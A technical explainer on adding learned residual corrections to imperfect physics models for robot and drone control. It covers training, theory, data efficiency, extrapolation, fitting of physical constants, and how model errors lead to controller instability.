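# Learning corrections to imperfect physics models for more reliable control

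## Controllers, physics models and learned corrections

A model-based controller predicts how a machine will respond to the available commands, then issues the one with the best predicted result. For most of the history of robotics, the predictions came from equations of mechanics that engineers wrote. Engineers can also fit a model to recorded data instead of using equations. A third approach keeps the equations and fits a function to their errors. The prediction is then the physics model's output plus a learned correction.

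### A drone near the ground

Landing a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is a good case to start from. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, describe such a drone by its state and its action. The state is everything about the drone that bears on what happens next: its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The action is the set of four motor speeds (squared, because thrust grows with the square of the speed). A model takes a state and an action and returns the next state or, what comes to the same thing, the rate at which the state is changing. For the drone's velocity $v$ the model is Newton's second law:

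$$m\dot v = mg + Rf_u + f_a$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $g$ is gravity, $f_u$ is the thrust of the rotors, $R$ rotates that thrust from the drone's axes into the room's, and $f_a$ is the force from all other aerodynamic effects. The usual model computes $f_u$ by adding up the squared motor speeds and multiplying by a measured coefficient, and it treats $f_a$ as zero. This causes little error when the drone flies slowly and high above the floor. Close to the floor, the air from the rotors interacts with the surface, which increases lift and reduces drag, so $f_a$ is no longer negligible. Aerospace engineers call this the ground effect.

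Suppose the extra lift is a tenth of the drone's weight. A model that omits it predicts a steady hover at a motor speed that actually accelerates the drone upward at about one metre per second squared. After half a second, the predicted height is off by about 12 centimetres, which is a large error for a drone trying to land.

The controller measures the drone's position, detects any deviation from its path and changes the motor speeds, which affects the next measurement. This is the closed loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, organises the field around this loop because a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations it uses for its next decision. Feedback can compensate for a good deal of model error, but only after the error has affected the drone's motion. Shi and colleagues note that the standard remedies,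 which build up a compensating command from past errors, often respond too slowly for a landing. Their controller calculates the force needed to return the drone to its path and subtracts a learned estimate of $f_a$ before the error appears.

Model predictive control (MPC) leans harder on the model. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, give the general form, which with slightly simpler notation is to start from the measured state $x_0$ and find the actions $u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}$ that minimise

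$$l_T(x_T)+\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} l_i(x_i,u_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=\hat f(x_i,u_i),\quad g_i(x_i,u_i)\le 0.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model, the costs $l_i$ might penalise distance from the landing path, and the constraints $g_i$ might cap the thrust. The controller carries out $u_0$, discards the rest of the plan, measures again and solves again. Jeon and colleagues do this 100 times a second for a humanoid robot of about 25 kilograms, planning 12 steps ahead. Only the first step of each plan starts from a measurement. The later steps start from the model's previous output, so an error in $\hat f$ enters the plan again at every step.

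### Why the equations are wrong

Some of a physics model's error comes from its constants. A quadrotor model needs a mass, a moment of inertia and the length of the rotor arms, and *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) lists a bias in any of these among the errors a learned correction may have to correct. For a car, the difficult constants are those in the classical tyre formulas. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, a survey of work up to August 2026, that these can be found only through extensive tests on expensive machines.

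Other errors come from effects missing from the equations. The same quadrotor paper gives as examples the dynamics of the propellers and motors and the drag of fast flight. Sometimes an effect is left out by oversight, but quite often the existing formula doesn't fit the case. Theoretical models of the ground effect, for example, assume steady airflow, but the air under a landing drone is mostly unsteady.

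Engineers also often simplify the geometry on purpose. Jeon and colleagues model their humanoid as touching the ground at only four points, a heel and a toe on each foot, and their planner keeps the equations of motion for the robot's trunk but drops those for its 18 powered joints. A fuller model would take too long to solve 100 times a second. A base model (the known physics equations, wrong to some degree) is therefore usually a compromise that could be improved with a faster computer or more engineering time.

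More careful measurement corrects only the first kind of error. In *Should You Derive, Or Let the Data Drive?*, Lam, Horesh and colleagues (2017) call the rest "model inadequacy", a term from the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan for the gap between a real process and the model's output when every input has its true value. They object to the habit of treating this gap as noise. Unlike sensor noise, the gap depends on the machine's state and the control, so one can try to learn it as a function of both.

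### Three models from the same data

The true dynamics are $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, and the base model is $\hat f$. An engineer who records a machine in operation gets a long list of triples, each made up of a state $x_t$, an action $u_t$ and the next state $x_{t+1}$. The engineer can use these data in three ways.

The first is to ignore it, or use it only to tune the constants, and predict with $\hat f$. The second is to fit a full model, a function with no physics equations in it, directly to $f$. Its training target for each triple is $x_{t+1}$. The third is to compute the residual $x_{t+1}-\hat f(x_t,u_t)$ for each triple, fit a function $r$ to those residuals, and predict with the corrected model

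$$\hat f(x,u)+r(x,u),\qquad r\approx f-\hat f.$$

For the drone, the residual is a force. Rearranging Newton's law gives $f_a=m\dot v-mg-Rf_u$, where every term on the right is either a measurement or an output of the base model. Shi and colleagues train a neural network on the resulting values of $f_a$. They leave the equation stating that position changes at the rate $v$ uncorrected, since it holds by definition. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) makes this choice explicit for a vehicle driving over varied terrain, using a matrix that fixes which parts of the state each learned component can affect. Each component is a separate Gaussian process, a regression method that returns an uncertainty along with its prediction.

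The second and third options use the same data and may use the same neural network, but they have different targets. The residual can be easier to learn when the physics already accounts for most of the motion. But the corrected model's error is $(f-\hat f)-r$, so the correction helps in a given state only if $r$ is closer to the true residual $f-\hat f$ than zero is. Where $r$ is badly off, the corrected model is less accurate than the physics alone.

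Seber and Braatz (2025), in *Improving N-Glycosylation and Biopharmaceutical Production Predictions Using AutoML-Built Residual Hybrid Models*, compared mechanistic equations, a neural network, and the equations corrected by a network. They used the models to predict how much of a cell culture's antibody output carries a given sugar structure, with no controller involved. On one data set, with only eight training points, the error in the predicted share of one structure was 2.18% for the equations, 22.8% for the network alone, and 1.33% for the corrected equations. On a second data set, with more data and a weaker mechanistic model, the network alone did best. It cut the equations' error by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with 1.2 for the corrected model. Seber and Braatz suspect that the quality of the equations and the amount of data explain the difference, and either would make sense.

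An engineer who has settled on the third option still has to decide how to train the correction and what to require of it. Wang and Yu (2021), in *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems*, distinguish two-stage training, which fits the physical constants first and then trains the network on the remaining error, from joint training, which adjusts both together. In joint training, the network can compensate for an error in the mass or the friction coefficient, so the constants may drift away from physically meaningful values. Piccinini and colleagues describe work on linear motors that adds a penalty to keep the constants near their physical values. Lam and colleagues set separate requirements for the corrected model (such as stability, if it is meant for control) and for the correction, which should stay small or simple. With little data, many functions fit the residuals equally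 well, so some further criterion is needed to choose among them.

The choice of inputs to the learned correction also matters. The quadrotor trajectory paper uses only the state, and argues that a correction learned under one controller will then transfer to others, including MPC, if the training flights were varied enough. Shi and colleagues also include the motor commands. This better reflects the physics of rotors near the ground, but it complicates control because the force the controller must cancel depends on the command it is about to send.

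### Where a correction can go

From here on, "learned correction" means adding $r$ to the base model's output. Process engineers call this a parallel structure. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) defines it as a structure in which the physics model can describe the system on its own and the learned part only improves the prediction.

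In a serial structure, the learned function comes before the physics equations and supplies an input they need. Many of the vehicle models that Piccinini and colleagues survey work this way, with a network computing the tyre forces and ordinary mechanics turning those forces into motion. Other systems use a network to clean up raw sensor readings before a physics-based estimator receives them. Schweidtmann and colleagues prefer the serial form where it is available, and illustrate the advantage with a toy problem in which three factors influence an outcome and measuring their effects and interactions takes eight experiments. If the form of one factor's influence is already known, say $x_3/(x_3+p)$, the learned function has only two inputs, four experiments are enough, and the model can predict outcomes for untested values of $x_3$. A parallel correction generally cannot be trusted to extrapolate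 beyond its training data in this way.

The drawback is that the equations now shape every output, so if their form is wrong, the whole model is biased. For the drone, a network that adjusts the thrust coefficient with height can reproduce the extra lift near the floor. It can't reproduce a sideways push the way an added force can, because thrust in the equation acts only along the rotor axis.

A learned correction can also be applied to the controller's action rather than to the physics model. Jeon and colleagues leave the MPC planner and its model unchanged and add a neural network's output to the joint torques the planner computes. They train the network in simulation with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error against a reward, so the training neither fits a residual nor improves predictions of the robot's behaviour. The method can still work well. In one simulated run, the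 robot was commanded to move at 2.25 metres per second while turning. Its limbs collided with each other under MPC alone, but it stayed upright with the added network.

The word "residual" has another use in deep learning. Deep networks often contain residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output so that the layer has to learn only the difference. The two uses are similar, since a full model that predicts the change in state from one step to the next is formally a correction to a base model in which the state never changes. But that base model contains no physics, and a network built from residual layers is still a full model unless someone adds the physics equations.

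### From grey boxes to robots

Engineers call a model derived purely from theory a white box, one fitted purely to data a black box, and a mixture of the two a grey box. Grey boxes that use neural networks date from the early 1990s and began in chemical engineering, where mass balances are reliable but reaction rates often aren't. In *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, Psichogios and Ungar (1992) modelled a bioreactor to which an operator adds feed over time. They kept the first-principles equations and used a neural network to estimate the process parameters that nobody could measure or easily derive, an arrangement now called a serial model. The hybrid needed far fewer training examples than a standard black-box network and extrapolated much more accurately.

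The parallel form appeared in the same year; Seber and Braatz credit it to Su and colleagues. Johansen and Foss (1992), in *Representing and Learning Unmodeled Dynamics with Neural Network Memories*, took an approach between the two forms, combining local models and using learning only for operating conditions that first principles describe poorly. In Thompson and Kramer's *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks* (1994), the simple process model governs the hybrid's predictions where there is no training data, a role that still matters for control. Process engineers came to call all these approaches "hybrid modelling", while control engineers used "grey-box", a looser term that also covers equations containing a few empirical formulas. This difference in vocabulary is probably one reason the idea seems to reappear as new every decade or so.

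Robotics adopted this approach gradually. Piccinini and colleagues trace an early case to 2010, when Nguyen-Tuong and Peters built a rigid-body model of a robot arm into a Gaussian process. By 2018 and 2019, researchers were putting learned corrections inside MPC for racing cars, and *Neural Lander* dates from the same period. The wider family of methods that build physics into a learned model has grown quickly since 2020. Additive corrections are now used to model racing cars, robot arms and the motion of pushed objects. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) puts one in the MPC of a legged robot, learns it while the robot is moving, and scales it down when it is uncertain. Piccinini and colleagues write that the additive approach spares the engineer from designing a special network, but that its performance depends on how faithful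 the original physics model is.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

Papers on learned corrections often promise more reliable control, which can mean either a smaller average error, such as a drone staying closer to its path, or fewer controller failures. A failure is the loss of the task or the machine, such as a dropped object or a crash. Gao and colleagues make a partly similar distinction between robustness and safety. They add that failures matter in practice because one may damage something or leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

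Tracking error and failure rate can rank controllers differently. One drone might land ten times, always 5 centimetres off the mark, while another lands nine times within a centimetre and flips over on the tenth. Averaged over completed landings, the second drone looks at least five times more accurate. Shi and colleagues report their landing results mainly as tracking error, while the humanoid that stayed upright where MPC alone failed is evidence about failures. The measures are connected because a large enough prediction error will cause a crash, but a correction can also remove error where the machine was never in danger and miss the one manoeuvre that tips it over.

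## How learning the error differs from learning the whole model

The only necessary difference between training a correction and training a full model is that the base model's prediction is subtracted from the correction's training targets. Adding the prediction back reverses this, so the subtraction adds no information about the machine beyond the base model's equations, and it isn't obvious that it should help. Whether it does depends on how much data there is, which solutions the training procedure favours when data are scarce, and which states the machine visits after training.

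### Training step by step

Suppose a drone's flight computer records the state and the motor commands every 0.02 seconds. Five minutes of flying yields about 15,000 triples of state, action and next state. For each triple, the engineer sets the base model to the measured state $x_t$, applies the recorded action $u_t$ and runs the model forward by 0.02 seconds. The model restarts from a measurement each time because, if it ran freely from take-off, it would drift away from the drone's actual path. After a few seconds, the gap would mostly reflect accumulated drift rather than what the physics lacks in the current state.

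Next comes the subtraction. Say the drone is sinking towards the floor at 0.50 metres per second, and the base model, which omits the ground effect, predicts no change. The next measurement is 0.48. The residual is 0.02 metres per second upward, or an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared after dividing by the time step. This is roughly the effect of the missing lift of a tenth of the drone's weight. The engineer then adjusts the weights of a network $r$ to minimise

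$$\sum_t \big\| \big(x_{t+1}-\hat f(x_t,u_t)\big) - r(x_t,u_t)\big\|^2 .$$

For a full model $h$, the sum contains $x_{t+1}-h(x_t,u_t)$ instead, and everything else stays the same.

In *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, Schoch and Ryll (2026) follow this recipe for an MPC planner in a robotics simulator, and they point out that subtraction can fail for orientations. Robots often store orientation as a quaternion $q$, a list of four numbers, and $-q$ describes the same orientation. If the sign flips between two samples, plain subtraction gives a large residual even when the robot has hardly turned. Schoch and Ryll therefore measure the rotation between the two orientations.

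Sensor noise is a more general problem. If each velocity reading in the drone example is off by about 0.01 metres per second, the difference between two readings is off by about 0.014, which becomes 0.7 metres per second squared after dividing by the time between them. The effect the engineer is looking for is only 1 metre per second squared. A full model trained on the same data has the same amount of noise in its target, but noise makes up a much larger share of the correction's target. Averaging over thousands of samples helps, provided the noise is random.

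The recipe also assumes that the residual depends only on the current state and action. *Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics* (2026) studies a structure for which this assumption fails. The base model describes how the structure deforms with heat, and it is correct as long as all the structure's pillars stick. Once some slip, the deformation depends on the loading history, so the same measured state can have different residuals. The paper adds internal states to the model to track the slip history and keeps the base model's matrices fixed.

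Many engineers also choose the network's starting point carefully. The last layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's signals by weights and adds constants called biases. If these weights and biases all start at zero, the network outputs zero everywhere, so the untrained corrected model equals the base model. Training can still begin because the gradient for the last layer's weights depends on the signals reaching them, which are not zero. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making predicted vehicle motion obey a physical model, starts its correction this way. So does *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026), whose correction is a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. An untrained full model, by contrast, outputs whatever its random starting weights produce.

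### One step or many

The loss above scores predictions one time step ahead, but a planner chains many steps together. A multi-step loss instead starts the corrected model at a measured state, feeds its predictions back into it for, say, 25 steps, and penalises the distance from the recorded path along the way. Schoch and Ryll add the two losses because one-step fitting alone does not control the error that builds up over repeated steps. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) derive a bound in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* under which that error grows exponentially with time in the worst case.

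Multi-step training also avoids some of the noise problem, because it compares positions and velocities directly instead of dividing a small difference by a short time step. For this reason, *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* uses it for a real quadrotor, on segments of 25 steps (half a second of flight). In simulation, an MPC with the multi-step correction tracked its path more closely than one with a correction trained on single-step labels. However, only the single-step network received the control input, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Multi-step training also takes more computation, because each update has to run the model forward through the whole segment and then pass gradients back through it.

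This also applies to full models, which can be trained with a multi-step loss. A fair comparison of corrected and full models should therefore use the same multi-step loss for both.

### What the subtraction changes

Any function $h$ equals $\hat f + (h-\hat f)$, so if the learner can represent every function, the possible corrected models are the same as the possible full models. With unlimited data from every state the machine can reach, both losses also have the same minimum, the true dynamics $f$. The base model $\hat f$ then has no effect on the result, however wrong it is, because the learned correction cancels its error.

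So the difference has to come from limited data, from whatever steers the learner when the data don't settle the answer, and from behaviour in states the data never covered. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large outputs or large weights, shows the mechanism most clearly. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, consider a flexible correction trained with a penalty of $\lambda$ times its squared size. The best correction is then not the residual but a shrunken version of it, $(f-\hat f)/(1+\lambda)$. Adding the base model back gives

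$$\hat f+\frac{f-\hat f}{1+\lambda}=\frac{f+\lambda \hat f}{1+\lambda},$$

a weighted average of the truth and the physics. The same penalty on a full model gives $f/(1+\lambda)$, a weighted average of the truth and zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, the corrected model keeps about 9% of the residual as error, while the full model keeps about 9% of the entire motion. If the physics already accounts for nine tenths of the motion, that is a tenfold difference in error from one and the same penalty.

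Starting the output weights at zero and then stopping training early has a similar effect, because the corrected model starts out identical to the physics model and training changes it only to a limited extent. In both cases, the prediction stays at the base model's value unless fitting the data changes it.

A full model also has a default prediction, which is often better than zero. El Asri, Sigaud and Thome (2024), in *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, explain why engineers usually train networks to predict the change in state. Over a short time step, the next state is nearly the same as the current one and the action has little visible effect, so a network that predicts the next state has trouble picking out the small change that matters. A network that predicts the change instead has "nothing moves" as its base model. This is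 a decent first guess for a robot arm moving slowly towards a cup. It is a bad one for a drone with its motors off, which gains almost 0.2 metres per second of downward speed every 0.02 seconds, as Newton's law predicts. Many published comparisons between corrected and full models therefore compare two base models, and the physics is worth writing down only if it predicts sufficiently better than "nothing moves".

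### A theory based on smoothness

The usual explanation for the advantage of corrections is that the residual is smoother than the full dynamics. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) gives this as the reason Gaussian processes can capture the residual well. Liang, Long and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into theorems in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. For a function $h$, this is the smallest number $L$ such that $|h(s)-h(s')|\le L\|s-s'\|$ for every pair of inputs.

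Their theorem on network size counts straight lines. A two-layer network built from ReLU units (each outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line) computes a function made of straight pieces, so a target that needs more pieces needs a larger network. Take a function on the interval from $a$ to $b$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, and allow a total area of $\varepsilon$ between the function and its approximation. In the worst case the number of pieces required is

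$$P=\left\lceil \frac{L(b-a)^2}{4\varepsilon}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof divides the interval into $P$ equal parts of width $\Delta x$ and joins the function's values at the ends of each part with a straight line. Because the function can't climb or fall faster than $L$, the gap is at most $L\Delta x/2$, in the middle, and the area of the gap is at most that of a triangle, $L\Delta x^2/4$. Adding up all $P$ triangles gives $L(b-a)^2/(4P)$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

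Liang and colleagues give an example in which the target is $\cos x-\sin x$ on the interval from 0 to 10 and the base model is $\cos x$, so the residual is $-\sin x$. The target's Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$ and the residual's is 1. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formula gives 71 pieces for the target ($\sqrt2\times100/2$, rounded up) and 50 for the residual, about 30% fewer.

Liang and colleagues counted the pieces these two curves need at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and found 134 for the target and 113 for the residual, a saving of only 16%. The formula gives 35,356 and 25,000, a saving of 29%. Its counts are much higher because it has to cover the most jagged function with a given Lipschitz constant, and a sine wave is far smoother. The target, $\cos x-\sin x$, is the same wave as the residual, shifted sideways and taller by a factor of $\sqrt2$. For smooth curves the number of pieces grows only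 with the square root of the height, so the target should need about 1.19 times as many pieces as the residual, which matches the counts.

The larger limitation is in the premises. Liang and colleagues assume that the residual has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the target. They do not prove it, and nobody could prove it for base models in general, since a base model of $-\cos x$ in the same example would leave a residual with a constant of $\sqrt5$, steeper than the target. The theorem establishes that *if* subtracting the physics leaves a smoother function, then a smaller network will do in the worst case. Whether it does leave a smoother function is a fact about a particular machine and a particular set of equations. (The proof also covers only functions of one variable. For more inputs, Liang and colleagues argue by analogy.)

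They offer two further results, on training speed and on data. The speed result looks weak. They take a standard bound for gradient descent, in which a smaller Lipschitz constant gives faster convergence, and apply it to the function the network has to learn. But training minimises the prediction error as a function of the network's weights, and a target with a smaller Lipschitz constant doesn't automatically give that error a smaller one. Their numerical example doesn't involve a network. It runs gradient descent on $\cos x-\sin x$ itself to find its minimum, which takes 71 iterations, compared with 57 for $-\sin x$.

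The data result also assumes that the largest possible loss is smaller for the residual than for the target, which is reasonable when the physics model is good. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of this largest loss, so halving the loss cuts the number to a quarter. However, the result only compares amounts of data that are sufficient, and a full model may need far less than its guarantee requires.

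### How much data each one needs

Liang and colleagues trained identical recurrent networks to predict how an automated car accelerates behind another car, using recordings from a Swedish test track. One network predicted the acceleration directly. The other predicted the error of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that computes acceleration from speed, gap and relative speed. With fewer than about 100 training samples, the corrected formula was clearly more accurate, and its results varied less from run to run. Beyond about 150 samples, the two were nearly equal. We would expect this pattern if the formula makes up for missing data.

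In their toy example, learning the residual still helped when data was plentiful. The network's estimation error was 44% lower on the residual than on the target with 10 samples of the sine curves, and 70% lower with 100,000. Samples beyond the first 1,000 add little information about a smooth function of one variable, so the remaining error probably comes from imperfect training. A model is therefore "flexible enough" only if its optimiser finds the best fit, which in practice it often doesn't.

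In the lecture slides *Deep Residual Learning for Control* (undated, but from about 2021), Guanya Shi, a co-author of *Neural Lander*, says that learning the whole model of a quadrotor takes one hour of flight data, while learning the residual takes about five minutes. The team did use five minutes of data, which a pilot collected by flying the drone by hand, and the resulting correction worked in landing tests. The slides cite no experiment for the one-hour figure, so the twelve-to-one ratio is not a measurement, though the hour may well be a sound estimate from someone who has trained such models.

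Other work makes the lower figure believable. The quadrotor in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories* needed just over 10,000 states recorded every 0.02 seconds, or about three and a half minutes of data. Piccinini and colleagues describe a model of a six-rotor drone that combines rigid-body physics with learned thrust and aerodynamic terms and needed three minutes of data. Neither case includes a comparison with a fully learned model of the same accuracy, so they don't show how much data the physics saved.

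El Asri and colleagues compared their method with TD-MPC, which learns its model entirely from data. They simulated six standard balancing and swing-up tasks with friction, gave their own method the frictionless equations plus a learned correction, and counted the samples each method took to reach 90% of its own best performance. On a pendulum, their method took about 2,000 samples and TD-MPC about 26,000. On a two-link swing-up task the counts were 15,000 and 135,000, and on the simplest version of that task they were 5,000 and 10,000. Part of the gain comes from practising on trajectories generated by the model, which El Asri and colleagues themselves credit for the efficiency, whereas TD-MPC learns from real samples only. The better model makes this practice useful, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The equations supplied were also nearly complete, with only friction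 missing.

### Away from the data

Outside the states in the recording, the training data place no constraint on either kind of model, and the prediction depends on how the learner fills the gap. For a Gaussian process, one can read the answer from the formula. A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, its guess before it has seen any data. If the engineer makes the base model the prior mean, the prediction for a new state and action $z$ is

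$$\hat f(z)+k(z,Z)\,\big(K+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}\big(y-\hat f(Z)\big).$$

Here $Z$ is the list of recorded states and actions, $y$ is the list of measured outcomes, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $K$ holds its values for every pair of recorded inputs. The last factor, $y-\hat f(Z)$, is the list of residuals. Using the base model as the prior mean is therefore the same as fitting an ordinary Gaussian process to the residuals and adding the result to the base model's prediction.

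With the most common kernel, similarity decays with distance like a bell curve. At three length scales (kernel widths) from the nearest data point, it is down to about 1%. The second term fades with it, and the prediction returns to $\hat f(z)$. If the prior mean is zero instead, the prediction returns to zero, so a model that predicts changes in state will predict that a drone far from its training data hangs motionless in the air. A decaying kernel returns the prediction to the physics model even where that model is inaccurate. Without decay, the prediction need not return to it. With a linear kernel, for instance, the correction keeps growing with distance.

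Gaussian processes also have practical drawbacks. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* mentions an earlier residual model that had to discard much of its data to run 1,000 times a second, and says that such models depend strongly on the kernel and on which tasks supplied the training data.

A neural correction has nothing built in that returns it to zero away from the training data. Far from the data, the output of a network of ReLU units continues in a straight line, so it can grow until it outweighs the physics model's prediction. A network of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, settles at a constant, but seldom at zero. Starting the output weights at zero doesn't prevent this, because every change that improves the fit on the data also alters the output elsewhere. The usual penalty on the correction's size doesn't prevent it either, because it covers only the states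 in the training set. Götte and Timmermann (2021), in *Composed Physics- and Data-driven System Identification for Non-autonomous Systems in Control Engineering*, draw the conventional conclusion that the training data should cover most of the states and inputs that will occur when the machine is running.

A learned correction can still help slightly outside its training conditions. The multi-step correction for the real quadrotor was trained on flights with a mean speed of 1.6 metres per second. On held-out flights of the same kind, it cut the error in predicted position from 0.097 to 0.067 metres, or by 31%. On more aggressive flights, at a mean of 2.7 metres per second, it helped less but still cut the error on average, from 0.114 to 0.093 metres, or by 18%. But according to Guanya Shi's slides, the *Neural Lander* correction was trained on flights over a floor, and the team needed new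 data and a retrained network to handle the airflow over a table.

A network that learns the whole model extrapolates no better than one that learns only the correction, and its errors can affect the entire prediction. In a corrected model, they affect only the correction, and the $\hat f$ term still follows Newton's laws wherever the drone flies.

### Dividing the motion between physics and network

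So far the base model has been fixed, so the residual has only one possible value in each state. But often the engineer also has to fit the constants in the physics. In two-stage training, which the freight model uses, those constants have to absorb effects the equations leave out.

Yin and colleagues demonstrate this with a damped pendulum. The frictionless equation can describe only a swing of constant height, so fitting it to a swing that dies away gives a distorted period, and the distortion changes with the length of the recording. In their simulations, the fitted period was off by 13.2% when they used the frictionless equation alone. Fitting the equation and a neural correction together reduced the error to 4.0%, and the predictions were far more accurate than those of the equation alone or of a fully learned model.

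The constants can still drift in joint training, because moving a term from the physics into the correction leaves their sum unchanged. For a pendulum, the network might learn a tenth of the gravity term or all of it, or the physics might shrink to zero, leaving the network to learn the whole model. These splits all fit the data equally well, but they differ in whether the fitted constants are physically meaningful and in how much of the prediction still follows physical laws when the machine operates outside the range of the training data.

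APHYNITY, the method of Yin and colleagues, picks one split by a minimum-norm rule. Among all pairs of a physics model $f_p$ and a correction $r$ that reproduce the data, it takes the pair with the smallest correction:

$$\min_{f_p,\;r}\ \|r\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_p+r=f\ \text{ on the data.}$$

Geometrically, the physics models with all possible constants form a surface, the true dynamics are a point off that surface, and the rule finds the nearest point on it. The answer is unique only if there is exactly one nearest point, as there is for a flat or convex set. In practice, training minimises the size of the correction plus a weighted prediction error, and raises the weight while any error remains. El Asri and colleagues use almost the same scheme, and Yu and colleagues add a fixed penalty on the size of the correction.

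In tests by Yin and colleagues, the rule helped mainly when the physics was already complete, by keeping an unnecessary network from interfering. When the pendulum equation left out friction, the error in the period was 4.0% with the rule and 4.5% when the equation and network were trained together without it. When the equation included friction, the average error in the constants was 0.45% with no network, 4.65% with a network trained without the rule, and 0.39% with the rule. In a simulation of two substances that spread and react, again with complete equations, the corresponding errors were 0.17%, 25.4% and about 0.1%.

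The smallest correction isn't always physically right, though. Yin and colleagues work through the example of a heavily damped pendulum with the motion $\theta=e^{-t}\cos t$ and conclude that minimising the correction recovers the true stiffness constant of 2. That is correct if the data cover angles and velocities evenly, so that the two are uncorrelated. Along a single decaying swing they are correlated, because the pendulum spends most of its time moving back towards the centre. Minimising the correction there gives a stiffness of $-2/3$, which has the wrong sign. The error is much smaller with lighter damping, and smaller still with varied data. Even so, the method attributes to the physics any part of the missing effect that resembles a physics term over the data used.

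Yu and colleagues fitted a simple vehicle model to recordings of real traffic at four intersections, learning a wheelbase for each vehicle and a penalised correction to the model. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave average wheelbases of 2.92, 2.79 and 2.72 metres. Longer vehicles got longer wheelbases in every run, so the fit had captured real differences between vehicles, but the average varied by 20 centimetres. The recordings contain no steering angles, and a longer wheelbase with sharper steering produces the same turn, so penalising the correction could not determine the correct wheelbase.

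The rule can also fail when the engineer doesn't know which physics terms to include and lets the training pick a few from a large library. Engineers usually keep the selection short with a penalty that shrinks every coefficient, and the network then fills in what the shrinkage removed. Richter and Kilbertus work out a case in which two library terms, each with a coefficient of 1, describe the dynamics exactly, so no network is needed. With a penalty of 0.05 on the coefficients and 0.1 on the correction, their formula gives coefficients of 0.725 and a network that supplies another 0.25 of each term.

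One solution is to penalise only the overlap between the correction and the library terms, leaving the rest of the correction free. The idea comes from control engineering. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) penalises the part of the network's output that the physics model could have produced. A follow-up, *Unifying Model-Based and Neural Network Feedforward* (2022), shows that this makes the fitted constants unique, although it notes that an ordinary penalty on size could do so too. The constants can still be wrong, because overlap, like size, depends on which states the data cover.

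Researchers can check the fitted constants in simulation, where they know the true values, but on a real machine they often have nothing to check them against. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) fits constants and a neural correction together, even when sensors measure only part of the state. It reports accurate constants in simulation and better predictions for a real vehicle.

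## How an error in the model becomes a controller failure

A controller uses its model only to choose commands, so a prediction error causes harm only by changing those commands. Many errors barely change them, but even a small error can lead to commands that make each deviation larger than the last, so that the machine diverges. The average prediction error over a test set doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't reliably predict whether a controller will fail.

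### A machine with one number for its state

Take a machine whose state is a single number $x$, its distance from where it should be. At each time step

$$x_{t+1}=a x_t+b u_t,\qquad a=1.2.$$

Without control, the deviation grows by 20% a step, much as a balanced pole tips over. The constant $b$ is the effect of one unit of command. Suppose the engineer knows $a$ but has only an estimate $\hat b$ of $b$. The controller picks the command that would bring the state to zero in one step if the estimate were right, which is $u=-(a/\hat b)x$. Putting this command into the true equation gives

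$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-b\,\frac{1.2}{\hat b}\,x_t=1.2\left(1-\frac{b}{\hat b}\right)x_t .$$

So every step multiplies the deviation by the same factor, and the deviation shrinks to zero if that factor is between $-1$ and $1$. This requires $b/\hat b$ to be between 0.167 and 1.833, so $\hat b$ must be between about $0.55b$ and $6b$.

| Estimate $\hat b$ | Prediction error per unit of command | Factor per step | Deviation after 10 steps, from 1 |
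|---|---|---|---|
| $5b$ | $4b$ | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| $2b$ | $b$ | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| $0.6b$ | $0.4b$ | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| $0.5b$ | $0.5b$ | −1.2 | 6.2 |
| $-0.1b$ | $1.1b$ | 13.2 | 160 billion |
| $-b$ | $2b$ | 2.4 | 6,300 |

The estimate $5b$ has the largest prediction error in the table, and the machine still recovers, though slowly. The estimate $0.5b$ has an eighth of that error, but the machine swings from side to side with growing amplitude. The stable range extends further above $b$ than below it because the controller divides by $\hat b$. An overestimate makes the commands too weak, but the machine becomes unstable only when they no longer offset its natural growth of 20% a step. An underestimate makes the commands too strong, so the machine overshoots. If $\hat b$ has the wrong sign, the controller pushes the machine away from its target, and the factor always exceeds 1.2, its value with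 no controller.

A model can be wrong by 100% in every prediction and still give perfect control. If the engineer mistakenly doubles both constants, to 2.4 and $2b$, every predicted state is twice the true one. But the command $-(2.4/2b)x$ is the same as with the right constants, so the machine still reaches its target in one step. A model can therefore be far off in the size of its predictions and still be safe, as long as it is right about which way a command moves the machine.

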